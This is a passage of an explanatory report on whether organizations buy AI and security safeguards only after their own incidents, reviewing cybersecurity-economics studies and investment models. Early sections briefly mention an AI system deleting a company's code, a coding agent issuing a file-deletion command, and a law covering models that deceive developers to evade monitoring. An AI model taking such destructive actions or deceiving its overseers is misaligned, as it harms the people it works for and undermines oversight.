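# Do organizations invest in AI safeguards only after suffering incidents themselves?

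## The question and what would answer it

AI safeguards are measures an organization pays for to make harm from artificial intelligence rarer or less severe. They include monitoring tools, security staff, testing before release, limits on what a system may do, and delaying a launch for more tests, which also costs money. Two kinds of organization have to decide how much to spend on safeguards. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Deployers use an AI system, usually one that another company built, in their own work or products.

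Many people suspect that organizations put off spending on safeguards until they suffer an incident themselves, and this suspicion is older than AI. The economics of computer security, a field that *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (Moore, 2024) dates to 2001, developed around the related question of why so many systems remain open to attacks that ordinary defences could stop.

### Incidents, near misses and safeguards

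An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or an outsider compromises it. For example, a 2017 data breach at the US credit bureau Equifax exposed the credit reports of 143 million customers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an intruder might enter a stolen password but fail a second identity check. Or a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, might issue a command to delete a company's files but lack the permission to do it. The identity check and the limit on the agent's permissions are both safeguards. A backup copy of the code is also a safeguard, although it only makes a deletion less harmful and does not prevent it.

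Definitions of "incident" vary considerably. Wei and Heim include near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves the word for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". Laws also differ, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, while California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. In cybersecurity, the survey of Israeli companies used in Gandal, Moore and colleagues' *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* covered attacks that a company had to handle, including failed attempts.

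These choices determine which organizations count as having had no incident. When a company tightens its controls after a near miss but before suffering any harm, its spending is proactive investment, meaning spending on safeguards before an organization's own incident. Under the broader definition, which counts near misses as incidents, the same spending would be reactive investment, meaning spending in response to such an incident.

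### Three claims inside the question

The strongest version of the claim is that organizations spend nothing on AI safeguards until they suffer an incident themselves. Testing it requires data on spending at organizations that have had no incident. Budgets near zero across that group would support the claim, and substantial budgets would refute it. The spending data would still need careful interpretation, because a company may buy only the minimum that a law or a large customer requires, or may be responding to an incident from ten years ago that predates the data.

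A more modest claim is that organizations spend more on safeguards after they have had an incident. Testing this requires spending figures from before and after the incident, since spending levels at a single point cannot show a change. It also requires figures for similar organizations that had no incident, because budgets change for many reasons. If both groups' spending grows by the same amount, the incident probably did not increase it.

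An incident may also change what organizations buy. A hacked company could keep its budget flat and move money from firewalls to backups, or from engineers to lawyers. Detecting this requires a breakdown of spending by product or job. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) separates the breadth of a company's protection (how many security functions its products cover) from its depth (how many products it has in total). A third firewall adds only depth, while a company's first tool for recovering lost data also adds breadth, and the two purchases can't be distinguished from the total budget alone.

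The claims can be true or false in any combination. A company might spend heavily on safeguards before its first incident and still double its budget afterwards. That would refute the claim that organizations invest only after an incident of their own, but it would be consistent with the weaker claim that incidents increase investment.

### What could move an organization to spend

Direct experience is what an organization learns from its own incidents. Vicarious learning is a change in one organization's behavior caused by another organization's incident, as when a retailer buys monitoring software after a rival's breach. It depends on organizations hearing about each other's incidents. Moore points out that companies would rather not reveal that they were attacked, so companies that have not yet been targeted cannot easily judge how likely an attack is or what it would cost them. A disclosure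 rule, meaning a legal duty to report incidents to a regulator, the people affected or the public, makes more incidents known.

Organizations can underspend on safeguards even when they know the risk, because some of the cost of an incident may be an externality, meaning it falls on people other than the organization that could have prevented it. The Equifax breach put customers and other financial institutions at risk of fraud, and it weakened US national security because some of the exposed records belonged to government employees with security clearances. Equifax did not bear the full cost of any of these harms.

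Moore gives a second example that involves both problems. Operators of pipelines and power systems connect their control equipment to the internet, against standard advice, because remote administration saves money. They know of few past attacks, and society would bear part of the losses from a serious one, so their choice may be rational. Experience can correct an operator's wrong estimate of the odds, but it will not by itself make the operator pay for other people's losses.

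An organization's response to an incident may be substantive, addressing the cause, or symbolic, mainly addressing appearances or legal exposure. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, illustrate the symbolic kind with a house that has an alarm company's sticker on the window but no alarm. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, treat recruiting security specialists as substantive and recruiting lawyers and public relations staff as relatively more symbolic.

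The line is blurry, since a new privacy lawyer may well change how a company stores data, and a new security officer may have no authority. Angst and colleagues describe a continuum and concede that outsiders can usually observe only the consequences of a practice, so they infer the difference statistically. An AI company's published safety policy is hard to classify for the same reason, at least until following it requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a release.

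### Comparing changes with four numbers

The standard way to test the claim about spending more is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design for studying cause and effect without an experiment. The simplest version needs four averages, and the ones below are invented.

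| Safeguard spending per employee | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked companies | $400 | $700 | $300 |
| Similar companies, not hacked | $500 | $650 | $150 |

The hacked companies added $300, but the other companies added $150 without being attacked, so the estimated effect of being hacked is (700 − 400) − (650 − 500) = $150. Looking only at the hacked companies' increase would overstate the effect. Looking only at the $50 gap between the two groups afterwards would understate it, because the hacked companies started from a lower level.

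*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions the subtraction needs to give the right answer. The central assumption, called parallel trends, is that average spending in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the attack, even if the groups started at different levels. The method also assumes that the attack had no effect before it happened, and that an attack on one company does not change what another company spends.

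That last assumption is a problem for this question because it rules out companies learning from attacks on others. Suppose $50 of the other companies' $150 increase came from reading about the attacks. Without the hacks, their increase would have been $100, so the true effect on the hacked companies would be $200. A small estimate can therefore mean either that the hacked companies learned little or that both groups learned.

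### Traps in the data

Researchers mostly see disclosed incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* lists silent failures and underreporting among the reasons harm from cyberattacks is hard to measure. Undisclosed incidents also put some victims in the comparison group. If one in five of the "not hacked" companies in the table had been hacked in the same period, kept quiet and responded as the known victims did, the true effect would be $187.50 instead of $150. Disclosed incidents are probably unusual, either too large to hide or covered by a reporting law, so the response to them may be unusual too.

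Incidents are also not random. Poorly protected organizations are easier to hit, and rich or prominent ones are more tempting targets. Some companies also buy safeguards because they were hit, so a simple correlation between safeguards and incidents is close to useless. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that naive statistics can make more security spending look like a cause of more break-ins. Gandal and colleagues use a 2017 government security directive to help establish which came first. Companies that fully implemented it had probably bought their protection before the later period in which the survey counted incidents.

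Difference-in-differences accounts for a permanent gap between the groups, but a temporary gap can bias its estimate. Suppose the hacked companies in the table normally spent $500, like the others, but attackers hit them after a year in which they spent only $400. Without the attack, their spending would have returned to $500 and also risen by the general $150, reaching $650. The attack would then explain only $50 of the final $700. Statisticians call this return towards the usual level "regression to the mean".

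Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated several versions of the problem. The bias disappeared in one version, where each year's figure starts from the previous year's, with no pull back towards normal, and the comparison group includes every unit not yet affected, even those affected later. It is unclear whether security budgets behave this way. Annual budgeting makes it plausible, but catching up after a lean year seems equally plausible. Checking that the two groups moved together beforehand helps somewhat, though Roth and colleagues caution that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence.

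Angst and colleagues describe a fairly steady increase in security budgets over about a decade in nearly all industries, so a before-and-after comparison will find that victims spend more even if the incident didn't affect their spending. Changes in record-keeping can also look like growth. The product database that Hajizada and colleagues use changed its classification system between 2018 and 2022, their "before" and "after" years. Because the change applied to both hacked and comparison companies, subtracting the comparison companies' growth from the hacked companies' growth should remove most of the distortion.

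Finally, successful prevention leaves no visible evidence. Moore explains that the benefit of a safeguard is the expected loss it prevents. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 million loss from 5% to 1% saves $200,000 a year on average, twice its cost. Yet even without the safeguard, no loss would occur in 95 years out of 100, so a manager looking back on a year without one cannot tell whether the safeguard prevented a loss or none would have happened anyway.

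Organizations that invested in safeguards early and well are less likely to have an incident, so they tend to be missing from any sample of victims. A study that looks only at victims will make organizations in general seem more reactive than they are.

### Why evidence from hacking and accidents bears on AI

AI incident records, the obvious place to look for an answer, are thin. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and public databases of AI incidents depend on media reports and submissions from the public. Older fields have longer and better records. Wei and Heim draw lessons for AI from nine US industries with established incident reporting, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and cybersecurity. They also cite normal accident theory, which implies that complex systems will eventually have severe incidents, whatever the technology.

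Security breaches are also useful evidence because the victims are often ordinary companies buying protection for software, which is roughly the position of an AI deployer. Industrial accidents, such as train wrecks, are useful because they are harder to conceal than breaches.

AI may still differ in ways that matter, including the possibility of rare, very large losses. Organizations can learn from their own incidents when those incidents are frequent and survivable. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, a 2009 paper that otherwise offers considerable support for reacting to attacks as they come, makes an exception for catastrophic ones, after which there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. When disasters are rare, years without one are weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the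 time. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the figure is about 99%, so a decade without a disaster barely helps distinguish the two levels of risk.

The other difference is that AI incidents often harm outsiders. Security has this problem too, as the Equifax breach shows, so the difference is one of degree, though it could be large. Wei and Heim list a $25.6 million scam, explicit deepfakes and election disinformation among the harms to which general-purpose AI has contributed. The main victims in cases like these are usually neither the developer nor the deployer. A company could have such an incident and lose very little, so its own experience would give it little financial reason to buy more safeguards unless courts, regulators or customers made it bear some of the cost.

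## What companies buy after they are hacked

Ransomware attackers encrypt a company's files and demand money to restore them. This stops the company's own work, whereas a leak of customer records mostly harms the customers, so ransomware victims have an obvious financial reason to buy safeguards afterwards.

Hajizada and colleagues studied 102 US organizations that publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. They matched each one to an organization of similar size, in the same narrow industry, that had not reported an attack. A commercial database showed which of 507 security products each group had installed in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022, after them.

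Companies that have been hacked put more weight on the breadth of their protection than on its depth. One measure of breadth is how many of the five security functions in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology framework a company covers: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Another is based on four core product categories. Firewalls filter network traffic, and identity and access management controls who can log in to what. Endpoint security protects laptops and other devices. Security information and event management collects activity records from across a network to help staff spot attacks.

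| Average per organization | Hacked, 2018 | Hacked, 2022 | Not hacked, 2018 | Not hacked, 2022 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.46 |
| Core categories (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All categories (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.43 |

The last column shows the difference-in-differences, which is the estimated effect of an attack. Hacked organizations added 0.88 security functions and the others added 0.42, so the estimated effect is 0.46, or about half a function. In the core categories, hacked organizations gained 0.60 and the others lost 0.04, so the estimated effect is 0.64, or about two extra categories for every three hacked organizations. The paper's regressions give nearly the same estimates, and both are statistically significant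 at the 1% level.

The unhacked organizations also bought more security products, doubling their average from 2.46 to 5.11 in four years. But their core coverage stayed at about 1.4 categories out of four, so their net growth was all in non-core categories. The hacked organizations added non-core categories at a similar pace (1.84 against 1.62), so about three quarters of the effect across all twelve categories comes from the four core ones.

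These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that organizations spend nothing until they suffer an incident. Both groups already owned about two and a half security products in 2018, although some may have bought them after earlier attacks. Hajizada and colleagues have better evidence that attacks changed what organizations bought than that attacks made them buy more. Their regression estimate is 1.5 extra products after an attack, but the margin of error runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3.

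### Limits of the ransomware comparison

The finding that unhacked organizations did not extend their core coverage is less certain than the gap between the groups. The database changed how it classifies products. Comparing the groups removes most of the resulting distortion, but the trend within a single group could still be distorted. If the change moved some products out of the core categories, unhacked organizations may have extended their core coverage after all, and hacked ones would have extended theirs by more than the data show.

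The database is also incomplete. It lists firewall software for only 27% of its firms, which seems too low. Gaps like this would bias the comparison if they were more common in one group, for example if the database company updated an organization's entry more carefully after a publicized attack. And a list of products leaves out prices, staff, training and settings, so an organization that responded to an attack by hiring three analysts and testing its backups every week would appear to have done nothing.

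Hajizada and colleagues often knew only the year of an attack, so they compared 2018 with 2022 and set aside the data for 2020. With data from only one earlier year, they could not check whether the two groups had been changing in parallel. The groups started at nearly the same level, which is reassuring, but the 2018 data would not show a temporary lapse in 2019 that let the attackers in and later corrected itself.

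The victims all come from a list of disclosed attacks on critical infrastructure, so the results may not apply to other kinds of companies, such as small software firms. The estimated effect would be too small if companies in the comparison group had undisclosed attacks of their own or learned from attacks on competitors.

The paper's other main result is that hacked organizations shifted towards the five largest vendors in each category and towards "platform" vendors, which sell products in at least two categories. In an earlier version, Hajizada and colleagues interpret this as a sign that victims believe the larger vendors' products are better, but concede that the data cannot show whether those products are better.

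Part of the shift may be hacked organizations catching up with the others. In 2018, unhacked organizations used 37% more platform-vendor products than those that were later hacked. By 2022 the two groups were almost level, at 7.25 and 7.31. The regression also uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from no such products to one counts almost seven times as much as going from one to two. A few organizations making their first purchase from a platform vendor could therefore account for much of the effect.

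### Security staff, lawyers and public relations

Bana and colleagues linked records of data breaches to companies' job postings and used difference-in-differences to estimate how postings changed after a breach. A breach makes a company about two percentage points more likely to post a cybersecurity job. Counting security, legal and public relations jobs together, the average breached company is willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages. This adds up to more than $300 million across the economy, but it is a small adjustment for each company.

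Breached companies often advertised for public relations staff before they advertised for security staff. A shortage of security specialists would not explain this order, because a posting shows when a company started looking, not when it hired someone. The reason may be that a company has to answer customers and reporters immediately but may need months to work out how the intruders got in and which skills it lacks. A company that cares more about its reputation than its security would also be expected to advertise in this order, and the postings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

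*Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier version of the study, sorted the job postings using a standard US classification of security work. Jobs managing and developing a company's security strategy were among the most common. This suggests some companies wanted to fix more than the weakness the intruders had used, though a job title is weak evidence of how much authority the job carries.

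Publicity seems to push companies towards improving their security. In a conference poster, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) found that companies whose media coverage jumped around the time of a breach were more likely to seek security staff, with a smaller increase for lawyers and public relations staff. If bad press mainly led companies to polish their image, the increase should have been larger for lawyers and public relations staff. They conclude that public scrutiny can make companies take account of the harm their breaches do to others. However, the breaches that attract the most coverage are probably also the largest and most expensive, so some of the extra hiring may be a response to the damage. Measuring attention with Google searches gave similar results but has the same problem.

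A company may spend more after a breach and still be unwilling to change its systems. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that companies increased the intensity of their IT investment after a breach but started fewer new IT projects. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to "threat rigidity", the tendency of an organization under threat to fall back on what it already does.

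### Small losses and large ones

Most breaches are far less dramatic than the ones in the news. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used a UK government telephone survey from 2018 to 2020 to study 722 firms that had suffered a breach or attack in the previous year. Interviewers asked each firm what it had done since its most disruptive breach to prevent another. Only 4.2% of the firms, about 30, said they had increased spending on cybersecurity.

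That number may be low because most of the breaches cost little, so it is weak evidence that even direct experience rarely leads to investment. Firms placed the cost of the breach in one of twelve bands, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and the average answer was just below the band for £1,000 to £5,000. Many firms may reasonably have decided that such a loss did not justify a bigger budget. A firm could also retrain its staff or change its settings without describing this as increased spending.

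Costlier breaches were more likely to lead to increased spending. Shaikh and Siponen estimate that each step up the cost scale raised the odds by about 27%. The effect appeared to depend on who discovered the breach. Each step raised the odds by about 69% when an outsider such as a customer, a bank or the police found it, and by about 12% when the firm did. Shaikh and Siponen argue that this is because a firm that learns of a breach from someone else also learns that its monitoring does not work.

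The result about discovery is weak. The reported p-value of 0.044 matches a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. The analysis also depends on the roughly 30 firms that increased their spending, spread across many industries and types of attack. It can show which victims were more likely to report an increase, but not whether breaches increased spending overall, because the survey did not follow firms over time and the analysis includes no firms without a breach.

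Still, the link with cost makes sense. If companies respond mainly to their own losses, incidents that mostly harm outsiders will probably lead to little extra spending.

Shaikh and Siponen also cite interviews by Weishäupl and colleagues with people who make security decisions. Firms in that study preferred to change nothing until an incident occurred. The unhacked organizations in the ransomware comparison fit this description only partly, because they bought many new products but did not close the gaps in their core protection.

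### Selling subsidiaries and replacing executives

Some companies respond to a breach by reorganizing. Say and Vasudeva (2020), in *Learning from Digital Failures?*, followed 8,760 publicly traded US companies from 2005 to 2016. Of these, 180 had breaches of personal data that involved a hacker or an insider. They examined whether companies responded by selling a subsidiary in an unrelated industry or replacing the chief technology officer.

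The study uses a hazard model, which estimates the rate at which an event happens among companies that have not yet experienced it. After a breach, companies sold unrelated subsidiaries at about five times the usual rate (a hazard ratio of about 5). In a smaller sample of 1,807 large companies, those that had been breached replaced the chief technology officer at about ten times the usual rate.

Only selling unrelated subsidiaries seemed to help. Companies that did so had a 58% lower rate of repeat breaches, while replacing the technology chief had no statistically significant effect. Say and Vasudeva reason that a company with many unrelated businesses runs many incompatible systems, so a simpler company can apply the same security practices everywhere. They describe replacing the technology chief as largely symbolic. One executive told them that after a breach, a new technology chief made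 a series of company-wide changes and left nine months later, and that the next two did not stay long either.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The 58% figure comes from 217 companies and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of more than 80% to a slight increase. For replacing the technology chief, the margin runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a sevenfold increase. A new technology chief could therefore be very helpful or very harmful, and the evidence does not show that the replacement is only symbolic. Say and Vasudeva also could not see whether companies sold the breached unit, and they did not test the effect of security spending.

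A company may do several of these things at once. Within six months of its massive breach, the US retailer Target had replaced its chief information officer, chief executive and chairman, and had launched a cybersecurity center. An outsider would struggle to tell which of these changes made the company safer.

Say and Vasudeva also describe Home Depot, another US retailer, which was breached in 2014. Former employees said the company had been slow to respond to threats since 2008. When they asked for new security software and training, managers kept answering, "We sell hammers." Its own staff had warned the company for six years, so a lack of information does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

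### Hospitals that bought protection early

US healthcare is one of the few industries where researchers can compare safeguards bought before a breach with those bought afterwards. Healthcare organizations must disclose breaches of patient data, and an industry database records which security tools each one uses. Kwon and Johnson (2014) combined these records for 2,386 organizations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. They classed a tool as a proactive investment if the organization adopted it before a breach, and as a reactive investment if the organization adopted it in response to one. The investment data covered 2005 to 2009, according to *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a Temple University course summary of the paper.

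Kwon and Johnson counted six kinds of tool: antivirus software, encryption, firewalls, intrusion detection, spam filters and user authentication. As a check, they repeated the analysis with estimated spending. They did not have the organizations' actual security budgets, so they multiplied each tool's typical price by the size of the organization. Intrusion detection came to about $355 per user over three years, for example, and encryption to $24.

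In the version of Kwon and Johnson's hazard model that measures investment in money, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a roughly 4% lower rate of later security failures. Reactive investment had no detectable effect. According to the Temple summary, proactive investment was also associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying patients, which is why Kwon and Johnson conclude that it is more cost-effective than reactive investment.

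Johnson's explanation, in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, is that an organization that invests early learns from having to look for its own weaknesses and decide where a failure is most likely. He compares this to a manufacturer recalling a product before anyone gets hurt. An organization that waits learns mainly about the weakness the last intruder happened to use.

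Another possible explanation is that organizations that invest early may be better run, while those that invest after an incident have usually already shown that they are vulnerable. Even an excellent tool could look useless if the hospitals that bought it had deeper problems. Kwon and Johnson correct statistically for this self-selection. The correction probably helps, but it relies on modelling why organizations invest early, and any reason left out of the model could still bias the comparison.

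Angst and colleagues point out that when one hospital in a health system had a breach, Kwon and Johnson treated later purchases by every hospital in the system as reactive, but did not count the breach against the other hospitals. Some of the "reactive" buyers therefore had no breach of their own and were responding to one at a sister hospital, which is closer to vicarious learning. The number of breached hospitals also depends heavily on whether a breach counts against the whole system. Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues, who counted a system's breach against all its members, found 515.

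Legal mandates weakened the benefit of proactive investment. Each unit of investment was associated with a failure rate about 1% lower in organizations subject to a mandate, compared with 4% lower in the others. The Temple summary suggests that organizations under a mandate may aim to satisfy the rule instead of analyzing their threats. A simpler explanation may be that mandates also bring in organizations that would never have bought the tools voluntarily and have little interest in using them well.

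In the same model, mandates themselves were associated with lower failure rates, so the result does not mean that they made security worse. They also did not significantly change the effect of reactive investment. The result concerns how much protection an organization gets from each purchase, and a rule that makes many reluctant organizations buy tools could still prevent more breaches overall.

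Kwon and Johnson also found that security investment had larger effects when measured across a whole state than within a single organization. They infer that one hospital's protection benefits others, which would leave each hospital with too little reason to buy it. Penalties did not necessarily give hospitals enough reason to invest. Johnson mentions that the health insurer WellPoint paid a $1.7 million fine for a breach involving more than 600,000 patients, or less than $3 per patient.

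### Why more tools can go with more breaches

Angst and colleagues' own study covered more hospitals over a longer period, from 2005 to 2013. The average hospital had about one of ten possible kinds of security tool in 2005 and more than four and a half in 2012. Yet hospitals with more tools had more breaches, and their risk of a breach also rose slightly faster over time.

Angst and colleagues' explanation is that tools protect a hospital only if it builds them into its daily work. A hospital that buys intrusion detection and never trains anyone to read the alerts has adopted it symbolically. They inferred which hospitals had done this by using a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the years. They identified the group whose risk rose at first and then stayed roughly level after 2006 as substantive adopters, and the group whose risk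 kept climbing as symbolic adopters.

Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller and part of smaller health systems. They were also more likely to be for-profit or faith-based and less likely to be teaching hospitals. By 2013, the model's predicted yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for the symbolic group than for the substantive group. But only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so if the model is accurate, at most about one hospital in eighteen can be in the symbolic group. Symbolic adoption in this sense may explain some very bad breach records, but it is not typical of hospitals.

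The argument is also partly circular. The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breach risk kept rising, so we would expect that group to have more breaches over time. The hospitals' characteristics are more informative, because Angst and colleagues had predicted most of them in advance from a theory of why organizations adopt practices for show. Even so, a small, old hospital may simply have less money for security staff.

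Another possible explanation for the puzzle is that hospitals bought tools after they were breached. Angst and colleagues measured each hospital's investment as its average number of tools over all the years with data. A hospital that had one tool, suffered a breach in 2008 and then bought five more would therefore count as a heavy investor that was breached anyway. If many hospitals reacted this way, those with more tools would show more breaches even if every tool worked perfectly.

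The Israeli study by Gandal, Moore and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it used the 2017 government directive to address this problem of reverse causality. Hajizada and colleagues describe its result as robust causal evidence that adopting security products before an incident significantly reduces the likelihood of a breach. Their judgment is not independent, since the two papers share three authors, and companies that fully followed the directive may have been more careful in other ways too. But the result agrees with Kwon and Johnson's finding on proactive investment, which came from a different country and a different method. Companies that wait for a breach before buying basic protection probably take more risk than they need to, even if some save money by waiting.

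## When waiting for an attack is the cheaper choice

Buying protection early seems to reduce breaches, but some of the money goes to defending against attacks that never come. An organization can avoid that expense by waiting to see which attacks occur. In several economic models, waiting can be cheaper even for an organization that calculates perfectly, although this depends heavily on the conditions.

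### How much protection is worth its price

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model that much of the later work extends. A company has a set of information to protect, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds against the protection already in place. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending a further amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should choose the z that maximizes

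[v − S(z, v)] × L − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it pays. At the best z, one more dollar of protection prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an attack is certain, a successful one would cost $400,000, and half of attacks succeed if the company spends nothing on security. The expected loss is then $200,000. In one of the forms Gordon and Loeb use, spending z lowers the chance of a breach from v to S = v/(1 + z/$100,000). Spending $100,000 would halve the chance of a breach and save $100,000, so the company would be no better off than if it had spent nothing. The best amount to spend is about $41,400, which cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 35% and leaves the company about $17,200 better off. A breach is still quite likely at that level of spending, so a breach alone doesn't show that a company spent too little.

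Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example, the best amount is 21%. The ceiling applies to spending on top of existing protection and assumes no fixed startup cost. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) cites proofs that extend the ceiling to many other functions, but also counterexamples, so it is a rule of thumb. In one of the two families, some information is too exposed to be worth protecting. With an L of $400,000 and similar assumptions about what protection achieves, the company should spend nothing extra once more than about 70% of attacks would succeed.

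The model covers a single period, as if the company had to buy all its protection again each year. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, assume that protection wears out gradually, which makes more of it worthwhile. If protection loses a quarter of its value each year and the company needs a 5% return on its money, the best stock of protection in the example is about $158,000 by their formula. Maintaining it would cost about $40,000 a year, slightly less than the best annual spending in the one-period model, and the chance of a breach would fall to 19%. A company that judges safeguards one budget year at a time will probably buy too few.

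### The option to buy later

A company that can buy a safeguard now can usually buy it next year. *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon's (2007) testimony to the US Congress, described a "wait-and-see" approach to safeguards whose benefits are hard to estimate. In finance, the right to postpone an investment is called a "real option", and it is worth more when the future is more uncertain.

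In an invented example, a new kind of attack has a 50% chance of appearing and, if it does, will cost a company $60,000 a year for four years. A $100,000 tool would stop it completely. Buying the tool now prevents an expected loss of $120,000, for an expected gain of $20,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor buying it.

But suppose the company waits a year and buys the tool only if the attack appears. If it does, the company loses $60,000 before buying the tool, then avoids the remaining $180,000. After paying for the tool, it is $80,000 better off than if it had never bought it. The expected gain from waiting is half of that, or $40,000, which is twice the gain from buying now.

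Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, see this pattern at Target. After its 2013 breach, the retailer told investors that it would accelerate a previously planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology. Target had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in security in the years before the breach, so it had postponed one safeguard rather than security as a whole.

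Deliberate delay and neglect look much the same from outside. Gordon told Congress that most executives would rather raise profits by increasing revenue than by cutting costs, because the stock market rewards growth. That preference puts safeguards at a disadvantage even when they are worth the cost. What a company did while it waited may show whether the delay was deliberate. A company that is delaying deliberately should be watching for the threat and should know what it will buy if the threat appears.

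A company can also find out whether a threat is real without waiting for an attack. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* points out that classic models of delay leave out the value of acting to reduce uncertainty. In the example, the company should pay $5,000 for a test that settles whether the attack will appear, if such a test is available. It would then buy the tool only if needed, for an expected gain of $65,000 ($70,000 minus the $5,000 for the test), compared with $40,000 from waiting. Information from other companies can reduce uncertainty in the same way.

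### Defending an online music store

Böhme and Moore (2010) model a contest with many rounds. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest route still open if that is profitable. The defender knows the cost of each defense but can only estimate the attacker's cost for each attack. Böhme and Moore call this the "iterated weakest link" because attackers keep finding the weakest point and defenders keep fixing it.

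UK banks had this experience when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the physical card, and losses from these frauds rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then gave customers devices to verify PINs for online transactions.

Böhme and Moore give a numerical example in which the defender has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5%, or $50,000, per round. They don't name a business, but the defender could be an online music store. The store faces 25 possible threats, and a successful attack costs it $25,000 and earns the attacker the same amount. The cheapest attack costs the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on in steps of $1,000.

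If the store knows these costs exactly, it needs 11 defenses. The eleventh attack costs $25,000, so the attacker would break even, and in the model, an attacker who breaks even still attacks. The twelfth costs $26,000, so the attacker would lose money. If the store bought only ten defenses, the attacker would use the eleventh route and the store would still lose the full $25,000.

Each defense the store adds costs more than the last, because defenses interfere with each other. A price of $1,000 per defense, plus $100 for every pair of defenses, reproduces the published returns. Eleven defenses contain 55 pairs, so they cost $11,000 + $5,500 = $16,500 per round. They prevent a loss of $25,000, for a net gain of $8,500, which is a 51.5% return on the $16,500 spent.

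The answer changes with the store's uncertainty about attack costs, which the table gives as the typical error in its estimates (the standard deviation), in thousands of dollars. The middle columns describe a store that can buy defenses only once, and the last three describe a store that can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty | Buys once: defenses | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add later: defenses bought in advance | Rounds with an attack | Return |
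|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A store that buys its defenses once will buy more of them if it is slightly uncertain about what attacks cost. The twelfth attack should cost $26,000, but there is about a 16% chance that it costs $25,000 or less. A twelfth defense costs $2,100 and prevents about $3,900 in expected losses, so it is worth buying. A thirteenth would cost $2,200 and save at most $600. With much more uncertainty, the store gives up on defending, because too many of the 25 attack routes might turn out to be cheap. Blocking all 25 would cost $55,000 per round, more than twice the loss from being attacked every time.

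A store that can add defenses later does much better. At an uncertainty of 1, it starts with nine defenses and adds others when attacks show they are needed. The published return implies average spending of about $15,400 per round, compared with $18,600 for the store that buys twelve at once. It saves about $3,200 per round but loses about $900 more to attacks. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures.

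Even at the highest uncertainty, the best plan includes buying three defenses before any attack. They cost $3,300, but average spending over the whole contest is about $14,200 per round, so the store buys most of its protection after attacks. A small first budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the store neglects security. Böhme and Moore find that, at moderate uncertainty, the store should buy more in advance if defenses require a large initial investment that it cannot recover.

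### Learning from attacks without overreacting

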